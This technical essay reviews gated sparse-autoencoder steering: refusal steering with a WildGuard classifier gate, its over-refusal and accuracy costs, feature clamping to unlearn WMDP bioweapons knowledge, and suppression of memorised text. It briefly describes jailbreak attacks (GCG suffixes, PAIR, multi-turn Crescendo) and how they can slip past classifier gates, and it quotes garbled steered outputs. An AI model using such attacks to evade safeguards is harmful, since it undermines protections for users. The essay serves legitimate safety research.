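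To clamp feature $i$, they overwrite its value $z_i$ with a constant $c$ before decoding. The decoder never reproduces the activations perfectly, so they add back the part it missed. All the other features then cancel out, which leaves

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction. This is ordinary steering with a strength that varies from token to token. The push is largest where the feature is inactive, as it should be on most harmless text, so always-on clamping is hardest on the inputs that need it least.

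To find a refusal feature, they asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and noted the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each feature to 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from the WildGuard test set. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) released this set of safe and unsafe requests, many of them disguised as role-play or hypothetical scenarios, along with a classifier for judging such requests.

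O'Brien and colleagues ranked the features by the share of unsafe prompts that Phi-3 Mini refused under steering, and used the top one, feature 22373, for their main experiments. Steering with it led the model to refuse 97% of the unsafe prompts, but also 65% of the safe ones. The second-ranked feature, 20528, gave 84% and 18%, so the ranking favoured the least selective feature. The 250 prompts used for the ranking came from the test set behind the headline results, so the refusal gains are probably slightly overstated.

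### The cost of steering every input

The first four rows below are refusal rates and the last three are accuracy scores, all in percent. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Measure | Unsteered | Always-on, clamp 10 | Always-on, clamp 12 | Gated, clamp 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, unsafe prompts | 58.33 | 90.65 | 96.02 | 85.90 |
| WildGuard, safe prompts | 6.03 | 40.63 | 68.36 | 9.10 |
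| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 90.50 | 92.00 | 94.00 | 94.50 |
| XSTest, safe prompts | 21.60 | 36.40 | 45.60 | 22.00 |
| MMLU | 68.80 | 58.62 | 35.98 | 66.19 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.00 | 60.11 | 53.82 | 65.65 |
| GSM8K | 82.50 | 69.98 | 35.56 | 84.69 |

At clamp 12, always-on steering raised the refusal rate by 37.69 percentage points on WildGuard's unsafe prompts and by 62.33 points on its safe prompts. The increase was smaller on unsafe prompts because the model already refused most of them. Of the prompts it would otherwise have answered, steering made it refuse about 90% of the unsafe ones and 66% of the safe ones. Steering was therefore somewhat selective, but the model refused too many harmless requests to be useful as a chatbot.

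The fall in MMLU accuracy is just as serious, because steering removed three-quarters of the model's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing among four options. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was getting more questions wrong. In one GSM8K problem, a building has 15 floors of eight units each, and three-quarters of the units are occupied. The steered model answered that 270 units were empty, when the correct number is 30. The MMLU results by subject are also evidence against over-refusal as the cause. Accuracy fell by 48 points in marketing, where a model has little reason to refuse, and by only 38 in security studies.

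Clamping the philosophy feature, number 216, could reduce accuracy even more. When asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the steered model mentioned Kant and the "noumenal" self. It also named Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. One extra feature can't establish a general rule, and this one is an imperfect control because it was also active in the Molotov refusal. Still, the experiment shows that the accuracy loss is not limited to features that cause refusal.

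Lower clamps do much less damage, and they still worked well against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attacks, which append an optimised string of characters that suppresses refusal. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped features 22373 and 20528 together at 4, the success rate of these attacks fell from 53.75% to 13.00%. MMLU fell only to 65.79%, and GSM8K rose to 84.46%. However, the researchers had optimised the strings against the unsteered model, and an attacker who knew about the steering might do better.

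Clamping feature 22373 to 4 lowered the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, only from 91.44% to 86.88%. A clamp of 12 lowered it to 10.01%, but that clamp also severely lowers the exam scores. A gate is most useful in cases like this, where only strong steering works.

### What the gate recovered

The gate is WildGuard, a classifier that Rao and colleagues made by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B. It detects whether a prompt is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful. O'Brien and colleagues clamp feature 22373 to 12 only when WildGuard classifies the prompt as harmful.

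Always-on steering raised the refusal rate on WildGuard's safe prompts by 62.33 points. The gate cut that increase to 3.07 points, a reduction of about 95%. On XSTest, the increase with the gate was 0.4 points, or one prompt out of 250. On WildGuard's unsafe prompts, gated steering kept 73% of the increase in refusals that always-on steering produced.

The gated model refused 10.12 percentage points fewer of the unsafe prompts than the always-on model. If misses explain the whole gap, the classifier missed at least 10% of those prompts. The misses may be concentrated on prompts where steering would have turned an answer into a refusal, because a disguise that gets Phi-3 Mini to answer may also get past the classifier. A gate that is good at catching obvious requests may then retain a smaller share of steering's effect than its recall, because the model tends to refuse those requests without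 steering.

Gating also gave a far better trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones than any always-on setting. The next table shows the change in refusal rate on WildGuard, in percentage points, relative to the unsteered model. The system prompt told the model to be responsible and to refuse persistent attempts to bypass its safety instructions.

| Set-up | Unsafe refusals gained | Safe refusals added | Gained per point added |
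|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 11.17 | 12.07 | 0.9 |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 20.77 | 13.44 | 1.5 |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 32.32 | 34.60 | 0.9 |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 37.69 | 62.33 | 0.6 |
| Feature 22373 at 12, gated | 27.57 | 3.07 | 9.0 |

The gentler feature, 20528, does better than 22373, but nowhere near as well as the gate. It also lowered MMLU to 57.51%.

An important baseline is missing, in which a developer skips the steering and returns a fixed refusal to every prompt the classifier flags. This should stop at least as many unsafe requests as the gated model did. Steering has an advantage only when the classifier flags a safe prompt and the steered model answers it anyway, which would probably not happen often with feature 22373 at 12.

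O'Brien and colleagues suggest that steering would be better used on borderline prompts, when the classifier is unsure. Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025) built a similar system in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*. It returns a fixed refusal if the estimated risk is above an upper threshold and does not intervene if the risk is below a lower one. Between the thresholds, it monitors the reply token by token and steers only while the risk is high.

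The gated test also covered only single prompts. Crescendo, an attack spread over up to ten turns, opens with innocent questions, such as one about the history of the Molotov cocktail, and works up to the harmful request. Always-on steering had reduced its average success rate from 55.92% to 32.58%. A prompt classifier could easily miss the early turns, so gated steering may keep much less than 73% of that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that gated steering probably inherits the classifier's weakness to jailbreaks.

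### A puzzle in the benchmark scores

The gated benchmark scores do not quite fit a gate that bypasses the SAE on safe prompts. The second column of scores below comes from runs with the SAE in place but no feature clamped:

| Benchmark | Unsteered, no SAE | SAE, no steering | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.80% | 66.46% | 66.19% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.00% | 66.25% | 65.65% |
| GSM8K | 82.50% | 85.67% | 84.69% |

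All three gated scores are closer to the second column than to the first. If safe prompts bypassed the SAE, only false triggers could have lowered MMLU by 2.61 points. Always-on steering lowered it by 32.82 points, so the gate would have had to fire on roughly 8% of the questions, assuming steering did average harm on those questions. But false triggers can't easily explain the 2.19-point rise in GSM8K, because always-on steering cut that score by more than half. The gated benchmark runs may have passed every prompt through the SAE, including the safe ones.

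In that case, the right baseline is the SAE without steering, and the gate's false triggers lower scores by only 0.27 points on MMLU and 0.98 on GSM8K. Dividing these losses by the losses from always-on steering, measured from the same baseline (30.48 and 50.11 points), gives estimated false-trigger rates of about 1% and 2%. Differences this small could also be noise. On this reading, most of the remaining MMLU loss comes from the SAE's imperfect copy of the activations, which a true bypass would recover but a better detector would not.

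### One classifier as gate and judge

The WildGuard classifier both triggers steering and labels Phi-3 Mini's replies to WildGuard prompts as refusals or non-refusals. It sees the prompt when it labels the reply, so if it misclassifies a prompt, it may misclassify the reply as well.

If the classifier mistakes an unsafe prompt for a safe one, the gate stays closed and the model answers. Always-on steering might have produced an evasive reply to the same prompt, but a judge that sees nothing wrong with the request may be less likely to count that reply as a refusal. This would understate how many refusals always-on steering adds on missed prompts, and therefore how many the gate loses. On prompts that the classifier flags, the judge may instead be too ready to count a vague or confused reply as a refusal. Such replies may be more common with steering, since clamping disrupts the model. Both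 errors would push the measured retained effect above its true value.

The size of this bias is unclear. On a set of replies to XSTest prompts, Rao and colleagues report that their classifier detected refusals with an F1 of 92.8, against 98.1 for GPT-4 and 71.0 for a keyword list. The classifier is therefore a decent judge overall, but its errors could still cluster on the prompts that it misclassifies when used as the gate. For XSTest, O'Brien and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, so the gate and the judge were different models, and the gate still prevented almost all of the added over-refusal. XSTest can't provide a similar check on the retained effect, because the unsteered model already refused 90.5% of its unsafe prompts and always-on steering gained only 3.5 points.

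Rao and colleagues also generated most of the classifier's training prompts with the same procedure as its test prompts. They included harmless prompts modelled on ten of XSTest's categories, such as words with two meanings ("kill" a process). Low false-trigger rates on WildGuard and XSTest are therefore to be expected, and the classifier may do worse on users' prompts.

A few of the gate's apparent misses and false triggers are probably prompts on which reasonable people disagree. Three people labelled each test prompt, and the majority vote decided the label. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was only moderate, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

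### Letting the feature act as its own gate

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to do without the classifier. Instead of setting feature 22373 to a constant, they multiplied whatever value it already had by a factor $k$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (k-1)\,z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

The steering is proportional to $z_i$, so nothing changes when the feature is absent and $z_i$ is zero. This makes the feature the condition detector for a graded gate, which would be an elegant solution if the feature were active only on harmful prompts.

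At a factor of 100, accuracy hardly changed, but refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 21.6% to 32.8%, with no gain on the unsafe ones. At 500, the model refused 74.0% of the safe prompts and 91.5% of the unsafe ones, up from 90.5%. MMLU fell to 1.80% and GSM8K to 31.08%. The MMLU score is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving a valid answer letter. Clamping the feature on every input had left MMLU higher, at 35.98%. The results for a factor of 250 show 43.70% for both benchmarks, which may be a copying error.

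This probably happens because the feature is weakly active on ordinary text. An activation of 0.05 is negligible, but multiplying it by 500 gives 25, about twice the clamp value that had already halved MMLU. The formula has no threshold to filter out these weak activations. Adding one might have protected the exam scores, and some unlearning methods use SAE features as triggers. A threshold would probably not have solved the problem on XSTest, where O'Brien and colleagues think alarming words in harmless prompts activate the feature. A feature that is effective at causing refusal may still be poor at detecting which prompts should be refused.

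### Would a better vector remove the need for a gate?

If feature 22373 is too blunt, an alternative to gating is to look for a vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests and leaves harmless ones alone. There is a simple reason to doubt that a fixed vector can do this. Take a harmful prompt with activations $\mathbf{h}_1$ and a harmless one with $\mathbf{h}_2$. Adding the same vector to both leaves the difference between them unchanged:

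$$(\mathbf{h}_1 + \alpha\mathbf{v}) - (\mathbf{h}_2 + \alpha\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_2.$$

Without a gate, steering adds the same vector to the harmful and the benign prompt, so any selectivity has to come from how later layers respond to the shift. Clamping is slightly worse than adding a fixed vector, since it sets the feature to the same value on both prompts and erases any difference in that feature between them. A gate that fires only on the harmful prompt adds $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to the difference between the two prompts' activations.

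In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested eleven vectors, each computed from a different kind of refusal or non-compliance, on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These kinds included refusals of hate speech, of unqualified professional advice, of requests with missing information and of questions that treat the model as a person. The vectors point in quite different directions, some almost at right angles, but Joad and colleagues found that they gave nearly identical trade-offs between refusal and over-refusal. The clearest difference was in how the model refused. Asked how to steal from an old lady, it might say that it lacked a body, that stealing is wrong or that it did not understand the question, depending on the vector.

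Their main results support this less strongly than they seem to, because the steering was so strong that there was little left to compare. With any of the eleven vectors, Gemma refused at least 98% of harmful prompts and 88% of benign ones. Results at lower strengths are more informative:

| Strength (Gemma) | Harmful prompts refused, range over 11 vectors | Benign prompts refused, range over 11 vectors |
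|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

At a strength of 10, the vectors are indeed much alike. At 30, the choice matters more: one vector gave 99% refusals on harmful prompts and 56% on benign ones, while another gave 98% and 82%. "Nearly identical" is too strong for that range. But no vector got to 98% on harmful prompts without refusing at least 56% of the benign ones. The test was deliberately hard, since half of its benign prompts were ones that the unsteered model had refused, so over-refusal in ordinary use should be lower. (The reported unsteered rate of 50% is difficult to reconcile with the lower over-refusal at a strength of 10, so the figures are better for comparing vectors than for measuring the effect of steering.)

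The choice of vector can matter much more for accuracy, which Joad and colleagues measured only by counting correct decisions to refuse or comply. O'Brien and colleagues tested two refusal features in Llama 3.1 8B, clamping feature 22992 to 2.5 and feature 28305 to 2.0. The model refused 76.53% of WildGuard's unsafe prompts with either feature, and it refused 7.94% of safe prompts with the first and 8.47% with the second. However, its GSM8K accuracy was 38.89% with the first and 76.57% with the second. Searching for a better vector is therefore worthwhile for accuracy, even if it does little to reduce over-refusal. A better vector would also make each of a gate's false triggers less harmful.

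The argument about fixed vectors does not apply to methods whose edit depends on the input. *REINS* (2026) chooses which features to suppress for each prompt and adds refusal features only at the first few positions of the answer. Yeon and colleagues use a bank of directions and scale each one by how closely the current activations align with it. They also train their SAE so that parts of the model that tend to be active together receive similar weights within a feature. On Llama 3 8B, replacing a standard SAE with theirs widened the gap between refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests.

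Yeon and colleagues changed only the SAE and credit the improvement to better steering directions. But the classifier that controls their gates takes the SAE's feature values as input, so replacing the SAE changed the gates as well as the directions. Some of the improvement may have come from better decisions about when to steer.

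## Token-level gates for hazardous knowledge and memorised text

CAST and the gate that O'Brien and colleagues built for Phi-3 Mini check once, from the prompt, whether to steer. A token-level gate checks at every token, so it can steer a few words of a reply and leave the rest alone. This suits behaviour that takes up only part of a text, such as reciting a memorised phone number in an otherwise ordinary answer. But the gate can also misfire at any of the hundreds of tokens in a reply.

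### How errors build up over a reply

Suppose the gate has a probability $p$ of a false trigger at each token of a benign reply, independently of the other tokens. The chance of at least one false trigger in $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^n, \qquad\text{for example}\qquad 1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

If a gate misfires on 0.1% of tokens, about 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one false trigger. Lowering that share to 5% would require a misfire rate of about one token in 10,000.

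The benign-cost formula still works if a false trigger means the gate fires at least once in a reply. But the harm per false trigger changes, because the gate no longer steers the whole reply. In the example above, an affected reply contains only 1.3 steered tokens on average and may read just as well as it would without steering.

Real triggers cluster, however, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a model computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it. A passage about viruses that sets off a gate once will probably do so again. If the same 0.1% of tokens came in runs of five, only about 10% of the answers would be affected, but each of those would have about five steered tokens.

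Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, report figures that show this clustering. They set their gate's threshold so that it would fire at about 10% of positions in ordinary text. Then they had Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, continue 1,174 passages that it showed no sign of having memorised, by 40 tokens each. They repeated the test with stricter gates that fire only after two or three consecutive tokens exceed the threshold. The last column below is calculated by assuming that each token independently has a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold.

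| Consecutive tokens required | Continuations with a trigger | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 49.7% | 30% |
| 3 | 31.5% | 3% |

Single triggers affect fewer continuations than independence predicts, while runs of three are about nine times as common as it predicts. A different firing rate during generation can't explain both. An independent rate low enough to give 78.4% in the first row would give only about 5% in the second.

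Clustering also matters for the intended effect, because one brief intervention may do little. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use a simple linear model of how steering carries over between tokens:

$$a_{t+1} = \phi\,a_t + (1-\phi)\,b + g\,m_t + \text{noise}.$$

Here $a_t$ is how well the activations at token $t$ match the wanted behaviour, $b$ is the level they settle at without steering, and $m_t$ is 1 if the gate steers that token and 0 otherwise. The constant $g$ is the shift from steering one token, and $\phi$ is the share of a shift that survives to the next token. Steering once therefore shifts successive tokens by $g$, $g\phi$, $g\phi^2$ and so on. If $\phi$ were 0.5, less than 1% of the shift would remain by the eighth token, whereas steering every token would hold the shift at $g/(1-\phi) = 2g$.

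A brief push can also have a lasting effect that the equation leaves out. If it changes a word, the model has to continue from the new word. But the new word often makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues examined interventions on single tokens in 111 passages that Pythia had copied from its training data. They classed 76% of the interventions as redundant and only 4% as critical to the verbatim copy. Another 8% were classed as harmful because the text lost a number or name and drifted in meaning.

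The choice of tokens matters as well as their number. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language and measured the perplexity of its replies to ordinary instructions. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. Steering a random half of the tokens gave 30.2, while steering the half that least matched the wanted behaviour gave 24.5. Another gate, which also tracks whether recent tokens have been falling short, gave 23.9. It responds more to a sustained shortfall than to a brief one, and its advantage in changing behaviour was clearest when it could steer only a few tokens.

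### Clamping features to suppress weapons knowledge

Unlearning methods try to remove a chosen body of knowledge from a model and preserve everything else. A common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Its biology part has 1,273 questions. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, looked for SAE features that were often active on text related to bioweapons and rarely active on Wikipedia articles. At every token, they then replaced the value $f_i$ of each selected feature by

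$$f_i' = \begin{cases} -c & \text{if } f_i > 0 \\ f_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This clamp leaves inactive features unchanged, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' clamp does not. Each feature therefore serves as both a condition detector with a threshold of zero and a steering direction.

The clamp needs a negative value. One WMDP question is about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. With a relevant feature set to zero, the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. With the feature set to about −20, which pushed the activations well outside their normal range, it gave a wrong answer with equally high probability.

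Farrell and colleagues found that clamping 10 to 20 features suppressed much of the biology knowledge in Gemma 2 2B. But the side effects were similar to or larger than those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. False triggers may be part of the reason, because they add up across features. Their example cut-off allows a feature to be active on up to 1% of Wikipedia tokens, so ten features could together flag up to 10% of tokens, enough to affect almost any long answer.

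They also tested whether the clamp's direction matters by keeping the original features as detectors but pushing along the directions of randomly chosen features. This greatly weakened the unlearning in Gemma 2 2B, but in the older Gemma 2B the random directions worked as well as the original ones. In the older model, any large disturbance seems to have been enough once the detector had found the right tokens.

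Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to make the clamp fire less often. They used the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has had no training as a chatbot, and tested two variants:

- **Clamp Prime** raises the trigger threshold slightly above zero, which they suspected would reduce false positives. Their best version clamps five features to −300.
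- **Refusal Clamp** watches ten features. If any of them exceeds 0.05, it leaves all ten alone and sets a single feature associated with refusal to −500.

It is unclear how much difference the higher threshold in Clamp Prime made. A sparse code should be zero for most features at any token, which leaves few tiny values to filter out. The published settings for the best Clamp Prime model also list the plain clamp, which fires above zero. If those settings are right, that model used the same gate as Farrell and colleagues.

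The name Refusal Clamp is also a little misleading. A large negative value should push the model away from refusal, if it has any specific effect, and a base model has little tendency to refuse anyway. The method more likely works by disrupting the model. The steered model produced gibberish when Khoriaty and colleagues attacked it with an optimised string of characters on one WMDP question.

### What the Alignment score hides

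Khoriaty and colleagues measured forgetting on the WMDP biology questions and retention on four MMLU subjects: high-school history, high-school geography, human aging and college computer science. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 58.60% | 57.10% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.50% | 58.34% | 0.8065 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.85% | 55.17% | 0.7964 |
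| Refusal Clamp | 27.18% | 53.52% | 0.8226 |

Their "Alignment" score combines the two results. It first computes retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{accuracy after} - 0.25}{\text{accuracy before} - 0.25}\right), \qquad \text{Alignment} = R_{\text{MMLU}}\,(1 - R_{\text{WMDP}}).$$

A small positive floor stops the numerator from becoming negative. For Refusal Clamp, the reported retention is 0.880 on MMLU and 0.065 on WMDP, so its score is $0.880 \times 0.935 = 0.823$. (The overall MMLU accuracies give a retention of 0.889 instead, perhaps because the reported figure averages over subjects in a different way.)

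Refusal Clamp gets the best score, although it lowered MMLU by 3.6 points and RMU did not lower it. The score is 0.8 both for a model that loses all its hazardous knowledge and a fifth of its other ability, and for a model that keeps all its other ability and a fifth of its hazardous knowledge. These models would be very different to use, especially if hazardous questions are rare and the loss of ability affects every user.

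A chance-level score on WMDP also doesn't show that a model has lost the knowledge, because a model that always picks the same letter scores at chance too. In Farrell and colleagues' test of RMU on Gemma 2B, the model chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. They therefore tested only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, which at least ensures that it had the knowledge to begin with.

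The MMLU questions are also easy benign inputs for this gate, since none of the four subjects is biology. Harmless questions about biology and public health would be harder. The ten features that trigger Refusal Clamp include references to mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic, safety rules for public spaces and statistics on disease cases, so a harmless question about any of these could trigger it.

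Finally, multiple-choice answers are a single letter long, so errors can't accumulate as they could over a written reply. Khoriaty and colleagues mention a cut-off of 0.0001 for how often a feature may be active in safe biology text. If that is a share of tokens, ten features could together fire on up to 0.1% of tokens, the same rate as in the 39% example. They report neither trigger rates nor a version that clamps at every token, so we can't tell from their results how much of the loss the gate prevented.

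### Pooling tokens into one decision

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, keep token-level detection but make one decision per sequence. They count the share of tokens on which any selected feature is active:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens with an active selected feature}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

The threshold is the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on Wikipedia text. If a sequence's $\rho$ exceeds it, the method clamps the selected features at every token, including tokens where they were inactive. Otherwise it changes nothing.

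This keeps false triggers from accumulating over long sequences. A few stray activations hardly move the average, and about 5% of sequences like those in the calibration text will trigger the gate, whatever their length. It also avoids interventions that are too brief, because a sequence that triggers the gate is steered throughout.

Muhamed and colleagues' method, which uses a pooled gate, reduced the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on WMDP biology to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for token-level clamping. They counted only questions that the original model had answered correctly in every ordering of the answer choices, so its accuracy started at 100%. They tuned each method to forget as much as possible while keeping at least 99% of MMLU accuracy. Part of the improvement came from choosing features differently. But when they compared the two gates with the same features,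 token-level clamping strong enough to remove the knowledge also lowered MMLU accuracy, while the pooled gate kept it above 99%.

Pooling probably works less well on long inputs. If an otherwise harmless 2,000-token document contains 40 tokens of hazardous material, those tokens raise $\rho$ by at most two percentage points, and the gate may miss them. A token-level gate would avoid this dilution.

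The method was also much better at suppressing facts than at suppressing exact wording. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the model on BBC news articles, then tried to make it forget some of them. Its score on questions about those articles fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while its score on other BBC articles barely changed (26.8 to 25.7). Verbatim recall of the forgotten articles fell only from 21.2 to 11.8, so preventing a model from copying a passage may need different treatment from preventing it from answering questions about the passage.

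### Separate directions to detect and correct memorised text

Gated subspace steering, Zhang and colleagues' method, is for exactly this problem. They count a training passage as memorised if the model, given its opening tokens, reproduces the rest exactly. To find out where in a passage the copying happens, they compare the model with a reference model that has seen the passage less often:

$$\omega_t = \log p_{\text{model}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

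In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models can predict "is", so $\omega_t$ is close to zero there. Only a model that has memorised the number can predict its digits, so $\omega_t$ is large on those. The positive signal is quite concentrated, with the top 10% of positions accounting for between 30% and 89% of the total across twelve combinations of model and dataset.

The reference model is needed only for calibration. While the model writes, the method reads its activations with a detection direction $\mathbf{u}$ and corrects them along a separate direction $\mathbf{v}$:

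$$\mathbf{h}_t' = \mathbf{h}_t - \beta\,g_t\,(\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{h}_t)\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad g_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{h}_t| > \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The detection and correction directions need different properties. The detection direction should respond strongly to activations at memorised positions and weakly elsewhere, which depends on how the activations are distributed. The correction direction should lower the probability of the memorised token, which depends on how the later layers respond. The best direction for one purpose may be poor for the other, much like O'Brien and colleagues' refusal feature, which could cause refusal but was bad at detecting when to refuse.

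To find the pair, Zhang and colleagues take the activations $\mathbf{h}_t$ at high-signal positions and the gradients $\mathbf{g}_t$, which point the way the activations would have to move to make the memorised tokens more likely. They choose $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ to maximise

$$\mathbf{u}^\top M\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad M = \sum_t \mathbf{h}_t\,\mathbf{g}_t^\top,$$

while holding the detector's average squared response on low-signal positions to a fixed size. Without this constraint, a detector could do well simply by responding strongly everywhere. A standard matrix decomposition gives the exact solution, with no training. On larger models they use a variant that contrasts high-signal with low-signal positions and steers in proportion to how far the response exceeds the threshold.

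The threshold $\epsilon$ is the detector score exceeded by a chosen share $\eta$ (usually 10%) of positions in some calibration text. Setting it this way requires no labels, but it fixes how often the gate fires without controlling its accuracy.

### Memorisation, perplexity and accuracy

In the table below, TinyMem is a suite of small models trained to memorise. The Qwen results are from one of three training runs. The last column gives perplexity or accuracy, depending on the task.

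| Model | Passages copied, unsteered / gated | Other ability, unsteered / gated |
|---|---|---|
| TinyMem, maths | 34.6% / 0% | accuracy 97.00% / 96.98% |
| TinyMem, language | 17.6% / 0% | perplexity 57.7 / 63.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 52.9% / 6.9% | perplexity 21.8 / 28.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.3% / 7.0% | perplexity 19.5 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, $\beta=3$ | 88.4% / 51.3% | accuracy 59.3% / 54.3% |
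| Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, $\beta=10$ | 88.4% / 24.6% | accuracy 59.3% / 46.0% |

The maths result is excellent, but it comes from a toy model. On the larger models, strong suppression greatly reduces fluency or accuracy even with the gate. The rate of exact copying also understates how much memorised content remains. At a low strength on Pythia-2.8B, exact copying fell from 53.5% to 24.8%, while the share of outputs that were close in meaning but not identical rose from 30.7% to 35.6%.

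Zhang and colleagues compared gated and ungated steering only on the TinyMem language model, so their accuracy results on larger models have no ungated comparison. On TinyMem, both versions eliminated copying at all eight levels of noise in the training data, but perplexity was 2.4 to 4.1 points lower with the gate than without it. In the main TinyMem test, gated steering left perplexity 5.4 points above the unsteered model. These figures suggest that the gate recovers roughly a third to two-fifths of the fluency that ungated steering loses. The gain is modest, probably because the ungated correction is already proportional to $\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{h}_t$, so it barely steers where the detector barely responds.

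A better detector could recover much more of the lost fluency. In a diagnostic test on Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and colleagues let the gate fire only at positions they already knew to be verbatim copying. Perplexity was 22.38, compared with 24.69 for the normal gate and 22.35 for the unsteered model. The share of passages copied exactly was 9.7%, compared with 8.5% for the normal gate. Nearly all the loss of fluency therefore came from steering at positions outside the copied text.

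False triggers also damaged accuracy when there was nothing to suppress. The researchers mixed fictional customer records into Qwen's training data. When each record appeared once, the unsteered model never reproduced a full record, but steering at $\beta=3$ still cut accuracy on GSM8K from 59.7% to 33.7%.

### Requiring two triggers in a row

Memorised passages usually span several tokens, so the gate could ignore isolated triggers and fire only from the second consecutive one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen models fine-tuned on real documents until they copied most of them. Without steering, the models copied 91% to 93% of passages, and perplexity on control documents was 1.09 for healthcare, 1.10 for finance and 1.46 for academia. Each cell below shows results for the single-token gate and then the two-token gate, both at $\beta=10$.

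| Documents | Passages copied | Control perplexity | Tokens steered | Log-perplexity added per steered token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2.7% / 60.0% | 20.89 / 1.77 | 9.8% / 1.5% | 30 / 32 |
| Finance | 5.4% / 56.4% | 22.50 / 1.78 | 11.4% / 1.9% | 26 / 25 |
| Academia | 9.4% / 47.7% | 3.01 / 1.81 | 10.0% / 2.9% | 7.2 / 7.4 |

The last column is calculated from the others by applying the benign-cost formula to tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average loss per token, so dividing its rise by the share of tokens steered gives the harm per trigger, assuming both figures describe the same text. This harm is almost the same for both gates, so the two-token rule helped by firing less often, not by avoiding the most harmful triggers. It cut the rise in log-perplexity by 70% to 84% but kept only 35% to 54% of the reduction in copying.

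On GSM8K, the single-token gate fired at least once in every memorised answer and in every legitimate answer that the unsteered model had got right. About a fifth of those legitimate answers became wrong. The two-token gate fired in 84% of them, and about 5% became wrong. However, it kept only a third of the reduction in copying.

The two-token rule worked better on Pythia-2.8B, where it kept 49.0 of the 52.3 points of reduction. Raising the threshold also makes a gate fire less often. When Zhang and colleagues raised the single-token gate's threshold to match the two-token gate's trigger rate, the single-token gate reduced copying by 45.4 points, with the same damage to correct predictions. Clustering therefore provides some information that a single token's score lacks, but in this test it added less than four points of reduction.

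### Moving the threshold to other text

A quantile threshold guarantees its firing rate only on text like the calibration text. Zhang and colleagues set one to fire at 10% of positions in the Pile, the large public collection on which Pythia was trained, and then ran the detector over other kinds of text:

| Text | Positions above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Pile, held out | 10.1% |
| UltraChat instructions | 12.7% |
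| Long passages (600 tokens) | 11.3% |
| Text with many names | 10.7% |
| GSM8K | 5.7% |
| Number-heavy answers | 3.8% |

The gate steers tokens more than three times as often on chat instructions as on number-heavy answers, at about 63 versus 19 per 500 tokens. Tehabsim and colleagues' jailbreak detector showed a similar but larger shift on real users' prompts.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the firing rate is "not a measured false-positive rate". Nobody has labelled which positions in the calibration text are memorised, so some of the 10% may be correct triggers. If a share $\pi$ of positions is memorised, and the gate has recall $r$ and false-trigger rate $f$ at those positions and the rest, then

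$$\text{firing rate} = \pi r + (1-\pi) f.$$

The firing rate alone doesn't determine the false-trigger rate, because it also depends on recall and the share of positions that are memorised. If 1% of positions were memorised and recall were 90%, a firing rate of 10% would imply a false-trigger rate of 9.2%. If 8% were memorised, the same firing rate and recall would imply a false-trigger rate of only 3%. The rates in the table also come from running the detector over fixed text. During generation, steering changes the words that follow, which changes the detector's later scores.

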